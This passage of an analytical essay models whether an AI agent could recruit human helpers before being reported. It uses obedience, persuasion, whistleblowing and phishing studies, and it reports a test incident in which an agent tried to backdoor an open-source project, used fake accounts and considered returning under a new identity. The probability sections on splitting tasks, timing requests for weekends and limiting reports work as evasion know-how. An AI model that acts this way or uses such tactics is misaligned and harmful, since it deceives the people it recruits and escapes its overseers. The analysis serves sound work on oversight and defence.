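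In their pooled analysis, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry found eight factors that changed people's behaviour, including how legitimate the experimenter seemed, how directly he gave orders and how far away he was. An agent that emails strangers is at a disadvantage on nearly all of these. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* explains that psychologists define obedience as meeting the demands of a legitimate authority, even against one's own values. An unknown email account has no such authority. Milgram's volunteers had agreed to take part in a scientific study, and to stop they had to defy a man in the same room. Someone who receives an email can refuse by ignoring it, or can ask a friend about it.

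Milgram tested part of this difference. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about one volunteer in five went to 450 volts. Some told him that they were raising the shocks while they kept giving the lowest one. An agent that can't watch its helpers has the same problem, since a helper may agree to do the work and then quietly not do it. Milgram's volunteers were also taking orders from a scientist they had met. A stranger asking people to do something they can see is harmful would probably get fewer than one in five to comply.

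There is less evidence about orders from machines. In an experiment at the University of Manitoba, Derek Cormier and colleagues (2013) had a small humanoid robot tell volunteers to keep renaming computer files, a deliberately tedious job. Even after saying they wanted to stop, 46% carried on for the full 80 minutes, compared with 86% under a human experimenter. This suggests that people give a machine some authority, though less than they give a person. But the robot was in the room and renaming files hurts nobody, so we can infer little about how people would respond to an agent that asks them by email to do harm.

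An agent can also use a person's authority by impersonating them, as the people who defrauded Arup did when they posed as its finance chief. The employee was then no longer deciding whether to help with a theft, because he didn't think one was taking place.

### Helpers who see only part of the plan

Unwitting helpers judge only the part of the plan they can see. If that part looks harmless, they have no moral reason to refuse, though they may still refuse because they are busy, the pay is too low or the request seems odd.

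The killing of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, is probably the best-documented case of people who said they had unknowingly helped with a murder. On 13 February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on his face at an airport in Kuala Lumpur, and he died within two hours. Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, said they thought it was a prank for a hidden-camera show. Most of what follows comes from their statements to the police and their lawyers' case in court.

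Huong's recruitment began in December 2016. According to Macau Daily Times' *Vietnamese recruited 2 months before Kim Jong Nam’s murder* (2018), a North Korean known as Mr Y first wanted to hire the owner of a Hanoi bar, but she declined because of family commitments and introduced him to Huong, a former co-worker who loved acting. Huong asked for $1,000 a month. For her first prank, she had to kiss a stranger on the cheek outside the opera house, but the stranger shied away.

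The next attempt also failed. Malay Mail (2018) reports that Huong flew to Kuala Lumpur with two of the organisers in early January and tried to surprise a man in a supermarket, but he told her off. Mr Y paid her $20 for the prank and a $250 salary for January. Radio Free Asia's *Video Shows Kim Murder Suspect Playing Prank in Hanoi, Defense Says* reports that airport cameras in Hanoi recorded her on 2 February running up to a man and apparently touching his face from behind. Two days later she flew back to Malaysia.

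A different organiser, who called himself James, hired Aisyah. Her lawyer said a taxi driver had approached her at a nightclub, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Jong Nam murder* (2018). According to KSL's *Court told woman in Kim Jong Nam killing was paid for pranks*, she was recruited on 5 January 2017 and performed her first pranks that day, for about $102. Over the next ten days she worked on five more, for about $165 a day including taxi fares. James then gave her $381 for a flight to Cambodia, where she performed what she believed were more pranks, according to Rappler.

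The payments to Aisyah in this account come to about $1,300, which is very little for an assassination, but the plot took much more time and effort than money. Four of the organisers travelled between three countries and supervised weeks of pranks, several of which didn't work. They worked with Aisyah for 39 days before the attack and with Huong for about two months.

The court heard of three women the organisers had wanted to hire, two of whom accepted, which would put *a* at about two-thirds. The true share may be much lower, because anyone else who said no had little reason to appear in the case. The bar owner's refusal is still informative, because she turned down what looked like harmless acting work for an ordinary reason.

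Whether the women were unwitting is still in dispute. Prosecutors maintained that the women knew they were handling poison. Euronews' *Trial to proceed for women accused of assassinating Kim Jong Un's brother* (2018) reports that in August 2018 the judge said the prank explanation had not persuaded him, citing the fact that the women had aimed for the eyes and then hurried to separate washrooms. But he was deciding only whether they had a case to answer. Prosecutors later dropped the murder charge against Aisyah and, as DW reports, reduced Huong's to causing hurt by dangerous weapons, for which she was sentenced to three years and four months.

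The trial therefore ended without a murder verdict, so it didn't settle what either woman believed. The weeks of paid pranks fit their own account better, since people who had knowingly agreed to an attack wouldn't need to be convinced that they were making a television show. Huong had also appeared in two prank videos for a YouTube channel in 2016, for about $13 each, so the offer resembled work she had already done.

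Helpers who think they are doing nothing wrong also don't hide what they are doing. Aisyah had photographs and videos of James on her phone and Facebook page, and her lawyer used their text messages in her defence. The four organisers left the country within hours of the attack. An agent can't rely on its plan staying secret once its helpers find out what they have done, although by then it may be too late to stop the harm.

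### What it costs to divide a task

Dividing a job into pieces may lead more people to accept each piece, but the agent then has to find someone for every piece. Suppose a share *a* of people would accept the whole job and a larger share *b* would accept any one of *n* pieces. The agent must make an average of 1/*a* requests to place the whole job and *n*/*b* to place all the pieces, so dividing the job reduces the number of requests only if *b* is more than *n* times *a*.

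For example, if 5% of people would accept the whole job, dividing it into four reduces the number of approaches needed if more than 20% would accept each piece. If 30% would accept the whole job, dividing it into four can't reduce the number, because the acceptance rate for each piece would have to be more than 120%. So division helps most with requests that nearly everyone would otherwise refuse.

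Splitting a task among more helpers requires more approaches, and it also makes the plan less reliable and sometimes slower. If each helper has an 80% chance of doing their piece properly, the chance that four of them all do so is 41%. If the pieces must be done in sequence, the critical path also includes four response times instead of one.

Each helper also needs a plausible explanation for what they are doing. The organisers in Kuala Lumpur had to explain why two women should touch a stranger's face in an airport, and they spent weeks making this seem normal. They could also watch the women practise and give them new instructions in person. An AI agent can send messages much faster than the four organisers could, but it can't be there when one helper turns up late and another does the wrong thing.

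Some gatekeeping jobs are very hard to split up, because a large part of a gatekeeper's role is to see enough to object. A maintainer can read a whole code change before merging it, and a bank clerk sees both the amount of a payment and its destination.

### How far persuasion can raise acceptance

An agent might also raise *a* by arguing well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders across four experiments and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed the policy by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

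Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than these debaters, even though they had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. It also beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points and ordinary members of the public by 8.2. Among participants who had opposed the policy they discussed, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group.

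The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it gives. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims was a better predictor of how far people changed their views than the number of accurate claims. This resembles the Fedora case, in which long replies reportedly wore down a maintainer. But the experiment's participants were paid to read their partner's messages, whereas a stranger can delete a long email.

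The fourth experiment measured how much people donated. Participants talked to the AI, talked to a professional fundraiser, or chatted about something unrelated, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the group that had the unrelated chat, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more and those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more.

By that measure the AI was about three times as effective. However, *a* depends on how many people say yes, and the share who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the fundraisers. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts. If an agent that would otherwise persuade 20% of people gained the same six points, it would still have to ask about 19 people, rather than 25, to get five helpers.

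The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. An AI with a slow plan would therefore have to keep persuading its helpers. The follow-up doesn't show how much of the effect remains after a day or a week, which matters more for a plan that has to finish within one run.

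An AI may gain more cooperation by building trust over several days than through one conversation. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, imitated the early part of a romance scam, in which a fraudster befriends someone by text before asking for money. Participants chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. They thought both were people, but one was an AI agent instructed not to reveal what it was. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the human partners with 18%.

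Only 22 people completed the study, so these percentages represent ten people for the AI and four for the human partners. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's rate runs from roughly a quarter to two-thirds. Ten others had withdrawn, and counting them as refusals lowers the AI's rate to 31%. The comparison between the partners is also uncertain because the AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, which may have been less appealing. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training who did this as part of their normal work, and Gressel and colleagues think experienced scammers would have done better.

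If 46% of people agree, the AI would need an average of 2.2 week-long friendships for each person who does, and it could conduct many of them at once. But more than half of the participants didn't install a free, harmless app for someone they had talked to every day for a week, so an innocent-looking request doesn't guarantee that most people will accept.

### From a small favour to a serious crime

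These persuasion results probably don't carry over to serious or illegal acts. The participants who gave up part of a £1 bonus were giving money they had just received to charity, whereas someone who knowingly moves stolen money may lose their job and go to prison. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that persuasion may work differently when the stakes are higher. They also cite earlier research in which an AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated, and in which information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. If changing people's opinions doesn't reliably get them to sign a petition, it is even less likely to get them to commit a crime.

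Professional criminals also seem to find the serious request harder than the friendly conversation. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff made first contact and built trust. Senior specialists took over when it was time to get the target's money. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that AI was part of their daily work, but insiders considered that stage too important to leave to AI.

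Victims of these scams can lose hundreds of thousands of dollars, so deception can get some people to do things with grave consequences. But the victims believe they are making a legal investment for their own benefit. If Huong and Aisyah's own account is true, the victims are much more like them than like someone who agrees to burn down a warehouse.

The obedience and persuasion experiments have opposite weaknesses as evidence about AI agents. Milgram's volunteers thought they were doing serious harm, but a scientist was supervising them in person. Hackenburg's and Gressel's participants dealt with an AI by text, but it asked very little of them. For an unwitting helper with a harmless-looking task, the 18% and 46% from the app study are reasonable starting estimates, with a wide margin on either side. Among people who understand that a stranger is asking them to commit a serious crime,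 the share who agree is probably well below the one in five who obeyed Milgram's experimenter by telephone, though the sabotage cases show that it isn't zero. If it were 1%, an agent would have to approach an average of 500 people to find five helpers, and many of the other 495 would know that someone had asked them to commit a crime.

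## How likely it is that someone reports

A report can do more damage to an agent's plan than a refusal, though it takes more effort. Someone can refuse an emailed request by deleting it, but to report it they have to decide that something is wrong, find somebody to tell and risk looking foolish.

Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange measured how many people refuse an unethical request and how many report it, in an experiment published in 2012. According to Vaia's *Disobedience and whistle blowing*, a study guide, they recruited undergraduates in a university cafeteria in Amsterdam. An experimenter described a planned study of sensory deprivation, which he said had caused panic and hallucinations in an earlier trial. He told each student to write a message persuading other students to take part, without mentioning these effects. He then left the student alone with a mailbox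 and forms from the university's research committee. Anyone who thought the study was unethical could tick a box on a form and post it.

Of the 149 students, about 77% complied and reported nothing, 14% refused, and 9% reported the study. Some of those who reported it had written the message first, so an agent can't assume that a person who complies won't report it later.

Another 138 students heard about the situation and predicted what they would do. Only 4% expected to comply, and nearly two-thirds expected to report the study, about seven times the share of participants who actually did. People seem to overestimate how likely they are to report. This is a reason to be wary of critics who dismiss a takeover story because somebody would surely have told the police.

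The 9% is 14 students, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 15%. The researchers found no personal characteristics that distinguished the students who reported, but with so few of them, only a large difference would have shown up.

The shares also depend on the task. *Defying unjust authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010) describes an earlier experiment in which participants were told to make increasingly hostile comments to another person whenever he failed a trial. Only 30% followed the orders throughout. Insulting a man directly is presumably harder than writing a misleading message to students you will never meet.

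It is hard to say whether strangers who hear from an agent would report more or less often than the Amsterdam students. The students had a form in front of them and a committee to send it to, and someone who gets an odd email usually has neither. But the students had to act against a scientist at their own university, and loyalty is less likely to stop someone from reporting an unknown email account.

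### How long insiders keep a secret

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for the chance that a conspiracy comes to light. His aim was to show that hoaxes on the scale of a faked moon landing would soon fall apart. He assumed that a single leak is enough to expose a conspiracy, and that each person who knows about it has the same small chance of leaking in any year, on purpose or by accident. If *N* people know the secret and each leaks at a rate of *p* per year, the chance of exposure within *t* years is approximately:

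1 − exp(−*Npt*)

Grimes estimated *p* from three conspiracies that insiders had exposed. Edward Snowden revealed the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated after penicillin became available. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI.

| Case | People who might have known | Years to exposure | Estimated *p* |
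|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and worked backwards to estimate *p*. He deliberately used high figures for the number of people. The 30,000, for example, is the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. The high figures make *p* a lower bound, and Grimes used the lowest of the three estimates in his calculations to favour the conspirators.

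The estimates depend heavily on how many people are assumed to have known. The best-known part of the FBI scandal involved 28 hair analysts. If they were the only people who knew, *p* would be about 4,400 in a million, more than a thousand times the figure Grimes used.

Three days after the paper came out, a reader pointed out a mathematical mistake. Grimes had also considered conspiracies that shrink as their members die, and his curves for these showed the chance of exposure rising and then falling. nmrqip (2016) explained in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the chance that a secret has already come out can't fall over time. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the changing risk over time. The mistake didn't affect the version for a constant number of people, which his conclusions relied on.

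Another reader, Martin Robbins, objected that nobody could get a general value of *p* from three cases when one estimate was more than 50 times as large as either of the others. Chris Bauch, the journal's handling editor, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. Robbins's objection doesn't weaken Grimes's arguments about huge hoaxes, because a higher *p* would only make those hoaxes fail sooner.

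The objection matters more for a small group. If 100 human allies had to keep an AI's plan secret for five years, the chance of exposure would be 0.2% at the lowest estimate and about 12% at the highest.

The published formula also behaves oddly for large groups. Grimes uses 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the chance of at least one leak in a year, where the simplified version has *Np*. The two are nearly equal for small groups, but the first can never exceed 1, however many people know the secret. Even if everyone on Earth knew, the formula would put the chance of exposure within 34.5 hours, the length of the longest reported AISI run, below 0.4%.

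With ten people, that chance is about one in six million at the lowest estimate of *p* and one in 100,000 at the highest. Grimes's insiders worked for the institution they exposed, and many had careers to lose. A stranger who gets an odd request has no obligation to the sender, so these figures should neither reassure nor alarm an agent's operator.

The timing also differs. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper that uses the corrected formula, Grimes calls the process memoryless, meaning that a secret is as likely to come out on one day as on any other. But people who report a strange email mostly do so soon after they read it.

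### Suspicious emails at work

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into opening a harmful file or giving away a password. They are a closer comparison for an agent's approach, because the recipient has no prior relationship with the sender and quickly decides what to do.

For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun sent simulated phishing emails to 14,773 employees of a large company over 15 months. Employees could report suspicious messages with a button the company added to its email program. Those who often used computers in their work reported 22% of the simulated emails they received. Those who rarely used computers reported about 10%, and those who used them mainly for repetitive tasks with specialised software reported about 8%.

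About 10% of employees' reports arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30% to 40% arrived within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 employees, eight to 25 would report it, with a high probability of at least one report in the first five minutes. By their figures, that probability is about 57% with eight reports and 93% with 25.

Verizon's yearly survey of security breaches suggests a lower baseline rate of reporting. According to DomainTools, an internet security company, the 2025 edition found that users reported about 5% of simulated phishing emails, or 21% if they had recently had training. Companies that often train their staff may also make reporting easier, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

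The latest edition, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, 62% of which involved a human element. That percentage doesn't measure how often people report attacks, because an attack that someone reports in time may never become a breach. The report's figures for simulated attacks are more useful. *2026 Verizon DBIR* (Ucar, 2026) quotes a median click rate of 1.4% for emails and about 2% for phone calls and text messages. The phone figure comes from only 35 campaigns, and Ucar runs a company that sells such simulations and supplied some of the data.

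In a comparison of the two editions, users were more than three times as likely to report a simulated phishing email as to click on it. The ratio is rough because the samples differ, but an agent whose messages look like ordinary phishing could expect more people to report it than to help it.

If each recipient decides independently, the chance of at least one report rises quickly with the number of people the agent approaches.

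| Share who report | 1 person | 5 people | 10 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | Over 99% |

The lowest figure for ten people, 40%, is more than two million times the probability that Grimes's lowest estimate gives for ten insiders over 34.5 hours.

These rates probably overstate how often people would report an agent outside the workplace. Employees have a report button and a department that wants their reports, while a freelancer or volunteer may not know whom to tell. The rates also come from messages that were meant to be recognisable as fraud, whereas a courier collecting an ordinary parcel would see nothing suspicious to report.

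People who fall for a message also tend to do so before anyone has reported it. DomainTools' *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024), a summary of that year's Verizon survey, puts the median time for users to fall for a phishing email at 49 seconds. In the study by Lain and colleagues, most reports took more than half an hour. If an agent needs someone to take only one quick action, such as entering a password, a report will often come too late to prevent it. Only 6% of people who took the dangerous action reported the email immediately afterwards.

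### People the agent never approached

The AISI and xz cases showed that someone the agent never approached may report a plan, so more people can report it than the agent has asked to help.

Suppose an agent asks one maintainer to accept a change, and the maintainer has a 10% chance of reporting it. If 200 other people see the request and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one person reports it rises to about 88%. With ten other people instead of 200, it would be about 19%.

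This calculation probably exaggerates the benefit of a large audience. Onlookers may not complain if they assume that someone else already has, and if 200 people glance at a page, not all of them will read the code.

Only the recipient may see a private message, but an organisation can use one report of it to protect people who received something similar. In the last five months of their study, Lain and colleagues received 918 reports of real phishing emails. They searched for similar messages and found 252 campaigns with a total of 28,830 emails, or about 31 for each report. This kind of search works best on mass mailings and would find less if an agent wrote to only one person.

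### From a warning to a stop

For a report to stop an agent's plan, someone has to notice that something is wrong, tell somebody else and be believed. Then someone has to trace the activity to the agent, and its operator has to act before the plan is finished.

Two of the cases Grimes used show how long it can take for people to be believed. Between 1992 and 1997, Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the FBI's forensic work, and they ignored him. People raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, several years before Buxtun exposed it. Grimes measured the time until the public found out, so his estimates of *p* leave out warnings that had no effect.

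People who receive reports have reason to be cautious because many reports are wrong. In the phishing study, 68% of reports were accurate, or 79% if reports of spam count as correct. Employees reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the simulation, and 3,531 of those were harmless. The company used software to sort the reported emails, so its staff had about one and a half to examine each day, but a volunteer who maintains a program has no such software.

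An agent can also dispute a report while people are still deciding whether to believe it. The Psychologist describes research by Marcia Miceli, Janet Near and colleagues (2012) on what encourages employees to speak out. Its suggestions include teaching employees what counts as sufficient evidence and preventing colleagues from discouraging them by dismissing what they saw. The invented engineer who vouched for the malicious code in AISI's test had much the same effect on the student, who began to doubt himself.

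Tracing the activity to an agent may be even harder. The recipient sees an email address or a username and may reasonably assume it belongs to a person. RentAHuman's own labels made that mistake more likely. The company that runs a platform may be able to identify the account's owner, but it first has to decide that the report is worth investigating.

Blocking an account is quicker than reporting it but may achieve less. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the agent in AISI's test considered returning under a new identity after people challenged it. Closing its account would have removed one identity but left the agent running.

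The network alert that ended that run bypassed most of these steps because it went directly to the operator, so no outsider had to work out who was responsible or convince anyone. AISI acted within an hour. An operator who is asleep would take longer, and one who wants the plan to succeed may never act.

Reports, like approvals, take longer outside office hours. Suppose an agent writes to ten people at ten on a Monday morning and needs until four on Tuesday afternoon to finish. One of them reports the message at half past ten, and the platform's staff confirm by the end of the day that it is suspicious. On Tuesday morning they identify the account's owner, who stops the agent at noon, four hours before it would have finished. If the agent had written on a Friday evening instead, the report might have waited until Monday, after the agent had finished.

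The chance of a stop is also lower than the chance of a report. If each of ten people has a 10% chance of reporting, there is a 65% chance that somebody does. Suppose only a quarter of reports lead to a stop in time. If each report succeeds or fails independently, the chance of a stop is about 22%. If all reports go to the same neglected inbox, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is about 16%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often a report about an AI agent reaches its operator.

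A late report can still limit the damage, as Freund's warning about xz did, but no report after the attack in Kuala Lumpur could have saved Kim Jong-nam.

### Shortening the path

A known contact point saves time at the start because people don't have to work out whom to tell. The phishing study gave employees one in the form of a reporting button, and they used it at a steady rate throughout the 15 months. But having a contact point often isn't enough to make people report. In the Amsterdam experiment, every student had a form and a mailbox available, and more than 90% didn't use them.

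A contact point for the agent's operator would save more time. If every message from an agent were labeled as AI-written and included an address for complaints, the recipient could skip most of the work of tracing it. An agent that intends to deceive people would leave these out, so the platform or the company that runs the model would have to add them.

Telling people what became of their reports may encourage them to make more. Lain and colleagues found that employees who had received confirmation of a correct report went on to report more emails than those who had not. However, the first group may simply have been better at spotting phishing, since everyone in it had made at least one correct report, while the second group included people who had only reported harmless emails.

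The usual training did not make employees more careful. Some of those who fell for a simulated email saw a page explaining their mistake. That group took 2,730 dangerous actions during the study, compared with 2,155 in the group without the page. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the respondents who remembered the page said that seeing it had made them feel safe. People who think their employer is already dealing with the problem have less reason to check a message or warn anyone.

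Checking early helps most when the request appears to come from someone the recipient knows. Ucar recommends that the employee call back on a number looked up in the company directory, not one the caller provides. If Arup's employee had telephoned head office before the first transfer, the company might have lost nothing. A bank's power to hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days also helps, because it delays the plan and gives a slow report time to arrive.

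## Whether such a plan fits within one run

An agent that needs several helpers has to get enough acceptances before anyone reports it, and the helpers then have to finish their work before the agent stops. A short calculation can combine acceptance rates, reporting rates and response times to estimate how likely this is.

Suppose the agent needs *k* helpers and it doesn't matter who they are. Each person it asks accepts with probability *a*, reports the request with probability *r*, and otherwise refuses or never answers. For now, assume that people decide independently, the agent never runs out of people to ask, and the first report stops the plan.

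### Acceptances before the first report

If each approach has a 0.20 chance of being accepted (*a*) and a 0.02 chance of being reported (*r*), 100 approaches produce on average 20 acceptances, two reports and 78 refusals or silences. The refusals and silences take up the agent's time but don't bring it closer to success or to being stopped. The chance that the next acceptance or report is an acceptance is therefore 20/22, or about 0.91. In general, this chance is *a*/(*a* + *r*).

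We can check this by adding up the ways an acceptance can come first. The first person may accept, which has chance *a*. Or the first person may neither accept nor report and the second may accept, which has chance (1 − *a* − *r*) × *a*, and so on. The sum is:

*a* × [1 + (1 − *a* − *r*) + (1 − *a* − *r*)² + …] = *a*/(*a* + *r*)

The agent needs this to happen *k* times in a row. Since people decide independently, we multiply the chances, and the chance of *k* acceptances before the first report is:

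(*a*/(*a* + *r*))^*k*

For five helpers, this is (0.20/0.22)^5, or about 0.62. The table shows the result for different reporting rates and numbers of helpers, with *a* fixed at 0.20.

| Helpers needed | 0.2% report | 2% report | 10% report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.0003 |

At a 2% reporting rate, the chance drops below one half once the plan needs eight helpers. A plan that needs dozens of people can survive only if almost nobody reports it.

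The result depends on the ratio of acceptances to reports, not on how common either is. If only 2% of people accepted and 0.2% reported, the chance would still be 0.62, but the agent would have to approach an average of 250 people to find five helpers, instead of 25.

This ratio varies widely between studies of reporting. In the Amsterdam experiment, 77% of students complied and 9% reported, which would give an agent a 0.58 chance of finding five helpers before anyone reported it. In the comparison of Verizon's two surveys, people were more than three times as likely to report a simulated phishing email as to click on it. With three reports for every acceptance, the chance would be about one in 1,000. An agent whose requests look like routine work might do much better than that, but nobody has measured how much.

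The formula also treats a refusal as harmless, which is true only if the agent can ask somebody else. If the plan also needs one particular gatekeeper, who accepts with probability 0.2, the overall probability falls from 0.62 to about 0.12.

### Five helpers and a 34.5-hour run

Whether the plan fits within a run also depends on time. The example below again uses *k* = 5, *a* = 0.20 and *r* = 0.02. It adds an average response time of 24 hours, with exponentially distributed waits, and a run of 34.5 hours. The run length comes from AISI's test, and the other inputs are assumptions. The acceptance rate is close to the 18% that human partners achieved in the app study. The reporting rate is lower than those in the phishing studies, on the assumption that the request looks fairly ordinary.

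If the agent asks one person at a time, it makes 25 approaches on average. At 24 hours each, these take about 600 hours, or 25 days, which is more than 17 times the length of the run. The chance of getting five acceptances within the run's 34.5 hours is only about one in 78,000.

Asking fifty people at once is much faster. On average ten will accept, and the agent needs only the first five. The waiting-time formula gives 24 × (1/10 + 1/9 + 1/8 + 1/7 + 1/6), or about 15.5 hours. The actual average is about 18 hours, because sometimes only six or seven people accept and the fifth acceptance comes late. About one time in 50, fewer than five people accept.

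The chance of five acceptances before the first report is still 0.62 if acceptances and reports arrive equally fast. Asking everyone at once brings all the answers forward but doesn't change their likely order. If reports took an average of 12 hours instead of 24, the chance would fall to about 0.48, and if they took 48 hours, it would rise to about 0.76. In the phishing studies, people who fell for a message usually did so within a minute, well before most reports arrived. But clicking a link takes little thought, and deciding whether to take on a job might take longer than deciding to report it.

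If the helpers then take 48 hours to do the work, the plan finishes after 63.5 hours, 29 hours after the run ends. The plan fits within the run only if the work takes 19 hours or less.

Meanwhile, the other people who got the request can still report it, because the agent can't take it back. Each of the fifty has a 2% chance of reporting at some point, and about 93% of those reports will have arrived by hour 63.5, so the chance that a given person has reported by then is about 1.86%. The chance that none of the fifty has is (1 − 0.0186)^50, or about 39%. Even if the work finished exactly when the run did, the chance of no report would be only 46%.

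| How the agent asks | Five acceptances after | Work finished after | Chance of no report by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person at a time | 600 hours | 648 hours | 0.62 |
| Fifty people at once | 15.5 hours | 63.5 hours | 0.39 |
| A hundred people at once | 6.7 hours | 54.7 hours | 0.16 |

An agent that asks one person at a time can stop after the fifth acceptance, so no requests are still open while the work is under way. Its chance of avoiding a report then stays at 0.62, provided that nobody who has already answered reconsiders. Asking a hundred people instead of fifty saves less than nine hours and cuts the chance of avoiding a report by more than half. The plan would still miss the deadline, because the 48 hours of work alone take longer than the run.

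### When reactions are linked

People don't react independently, if only because they all read the same request. Hardly anyone will report a request that sounds routine, but many people will report one that sounds strange. Suppose nine plans in ten make a request that nobody would report, and the tenth makes one that 20% of people report. The average reporting rate is still 2%. But the nine are certain to find five helpers before a report, while the tenth has a 0.03 chance of doing so. The average chance is 0.90, much higher than the 0.62 that the formula gives.

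An average reporting rate can therefore make most plans look more fragile than they are, and some look safer than they are. In this example, a single report would show that the agent had made the suspicious kind of request, so the agent should expect more reports.

People also talk to each other. Suppose everyone who is about to accept first mentions the request to a friend, and one friend in ten reports it, which also ends that helper's involvement. The acceptance rate falls from 20% to 18% and the reporting rate doubles to 4%, so the chance of finding five helpers before anyone reports the request falls from 0.62 to 0.37. Such conversations are more likely if the helpers work in the same office. Strangers in different cities may never learn about each other, though one of them might search for the sender's name and find a complaint.

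A public warning can have a larger effect, because it reaches people who have not answered yet. The formula assumes that the first report stops the plan, but a warning may leave the agent running and make everyone else harder to persuade. Suppose three people have accepted when a warning appears, and the acceptance rate then falls from 20% to 5%. Finding the last two helpers takes an average of 40 approaches instead of 10. The three who accepted may also read the warning and drop out.

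The AISI case is the only evidence here about how one person's suspicion affects another's answer to an AI agent. A stranger's warning came before the maintainer's refusal, but it didn't stop the agent. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent went through three versions of its malicious code, replacing each after people called it out. It kept trying to persuade the same maintainer in a discussion where the warning was already visible. This is consistent with one warning making later requests less likely to succeed, but we can't tell from a single maintainer how far a warning would spread among fifty strangers.

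The person who receives a report may also ignore it. If each report independently has a one in four chance of stopping the plan, the effective reporting rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, and the agent's chance of getting five acceptances before it is stopped rises from 0.62 to 0.88. If all reports go to one inbox that someone reads in only a quarter of runs, the chance is 0.25 × 0.62 + 0.75, or about 0.91. Both cases remove more than two-thirds of the protection from reporting.

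### Hours or tokens

The deadline is less certain than it appears in the example, because published accounts disagree about how the 34.5-hour run ended. AISI says it terminated all the runs within an hour of the network alert. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the agent kept attacking until it reached its token limit. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) says the agent's allotted time ran out.

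AISI's account is compatible with either of the others, because this run may already have ended when staff stopped the rest. In that case, the alert exposed the agent's behaviour but did not end its run. The disagreement over tokens versus time is harder to resolve, and it matters a great deal for a plan that depends on people.

The agent in the worked example needs 63.5 hours, so it would run out of time if the 34.5 hours was a time limit. If the limit was on tokens instead, 34.5 hours is only how long the budget lasted for an agent that was busy writing code, opening accounts and arguing with a stranger. An agent that spent half its time waiting might have made the same budget last 69 hours, which would be long enough.

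Waiting uses up part of a run because the agent has to check for replies. Chaos Labs reports that AISI reviewed 212,840 messages from the 122 runs, an average of about 1,745 per run. Suppose an agent checks its email every half hour, as often as the agent in the matplotlib case checked its pull requests, and each check adds two messages to its record, a command and a result. Over 63.5 hours, the checks would add about 254 messages, or 15% of an average run. Over 600 hours, they would add 2,400, which is more than an average run contains. Checking twice a day would reduce the 600-hour total to 100. The number of messages is only a rough guide to the number of tokens, since messages vary in length and the model may have to process its earlier notes again at each check.

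An agent can save tokens this way only if the software around it allows it to pause. Some systems give an agent fixed working hours instead. The AI Village agents had about 50 hours of running time during their 34-day project to organise a celebration, and they kept their memories overnight. A twelve-hour wait for a reply might use none of their working time, or the reply might arrive just after they had stopped for the day.

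A long wait could also give the agent a chance to abandon its plan, but Mythos 5 rarely stopped once an attack was under way. Anthropic tested this in replays of the incident, published in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). According to Infobae, the chance that the model would start the attack fell from 83% to 13% when researchers edited its notes beforehand to warn that real people could be harmed. After the attack had started, the model stopped of its own accord in 2% of replays. Explicit evidence that the developers were real raised this to 5%.

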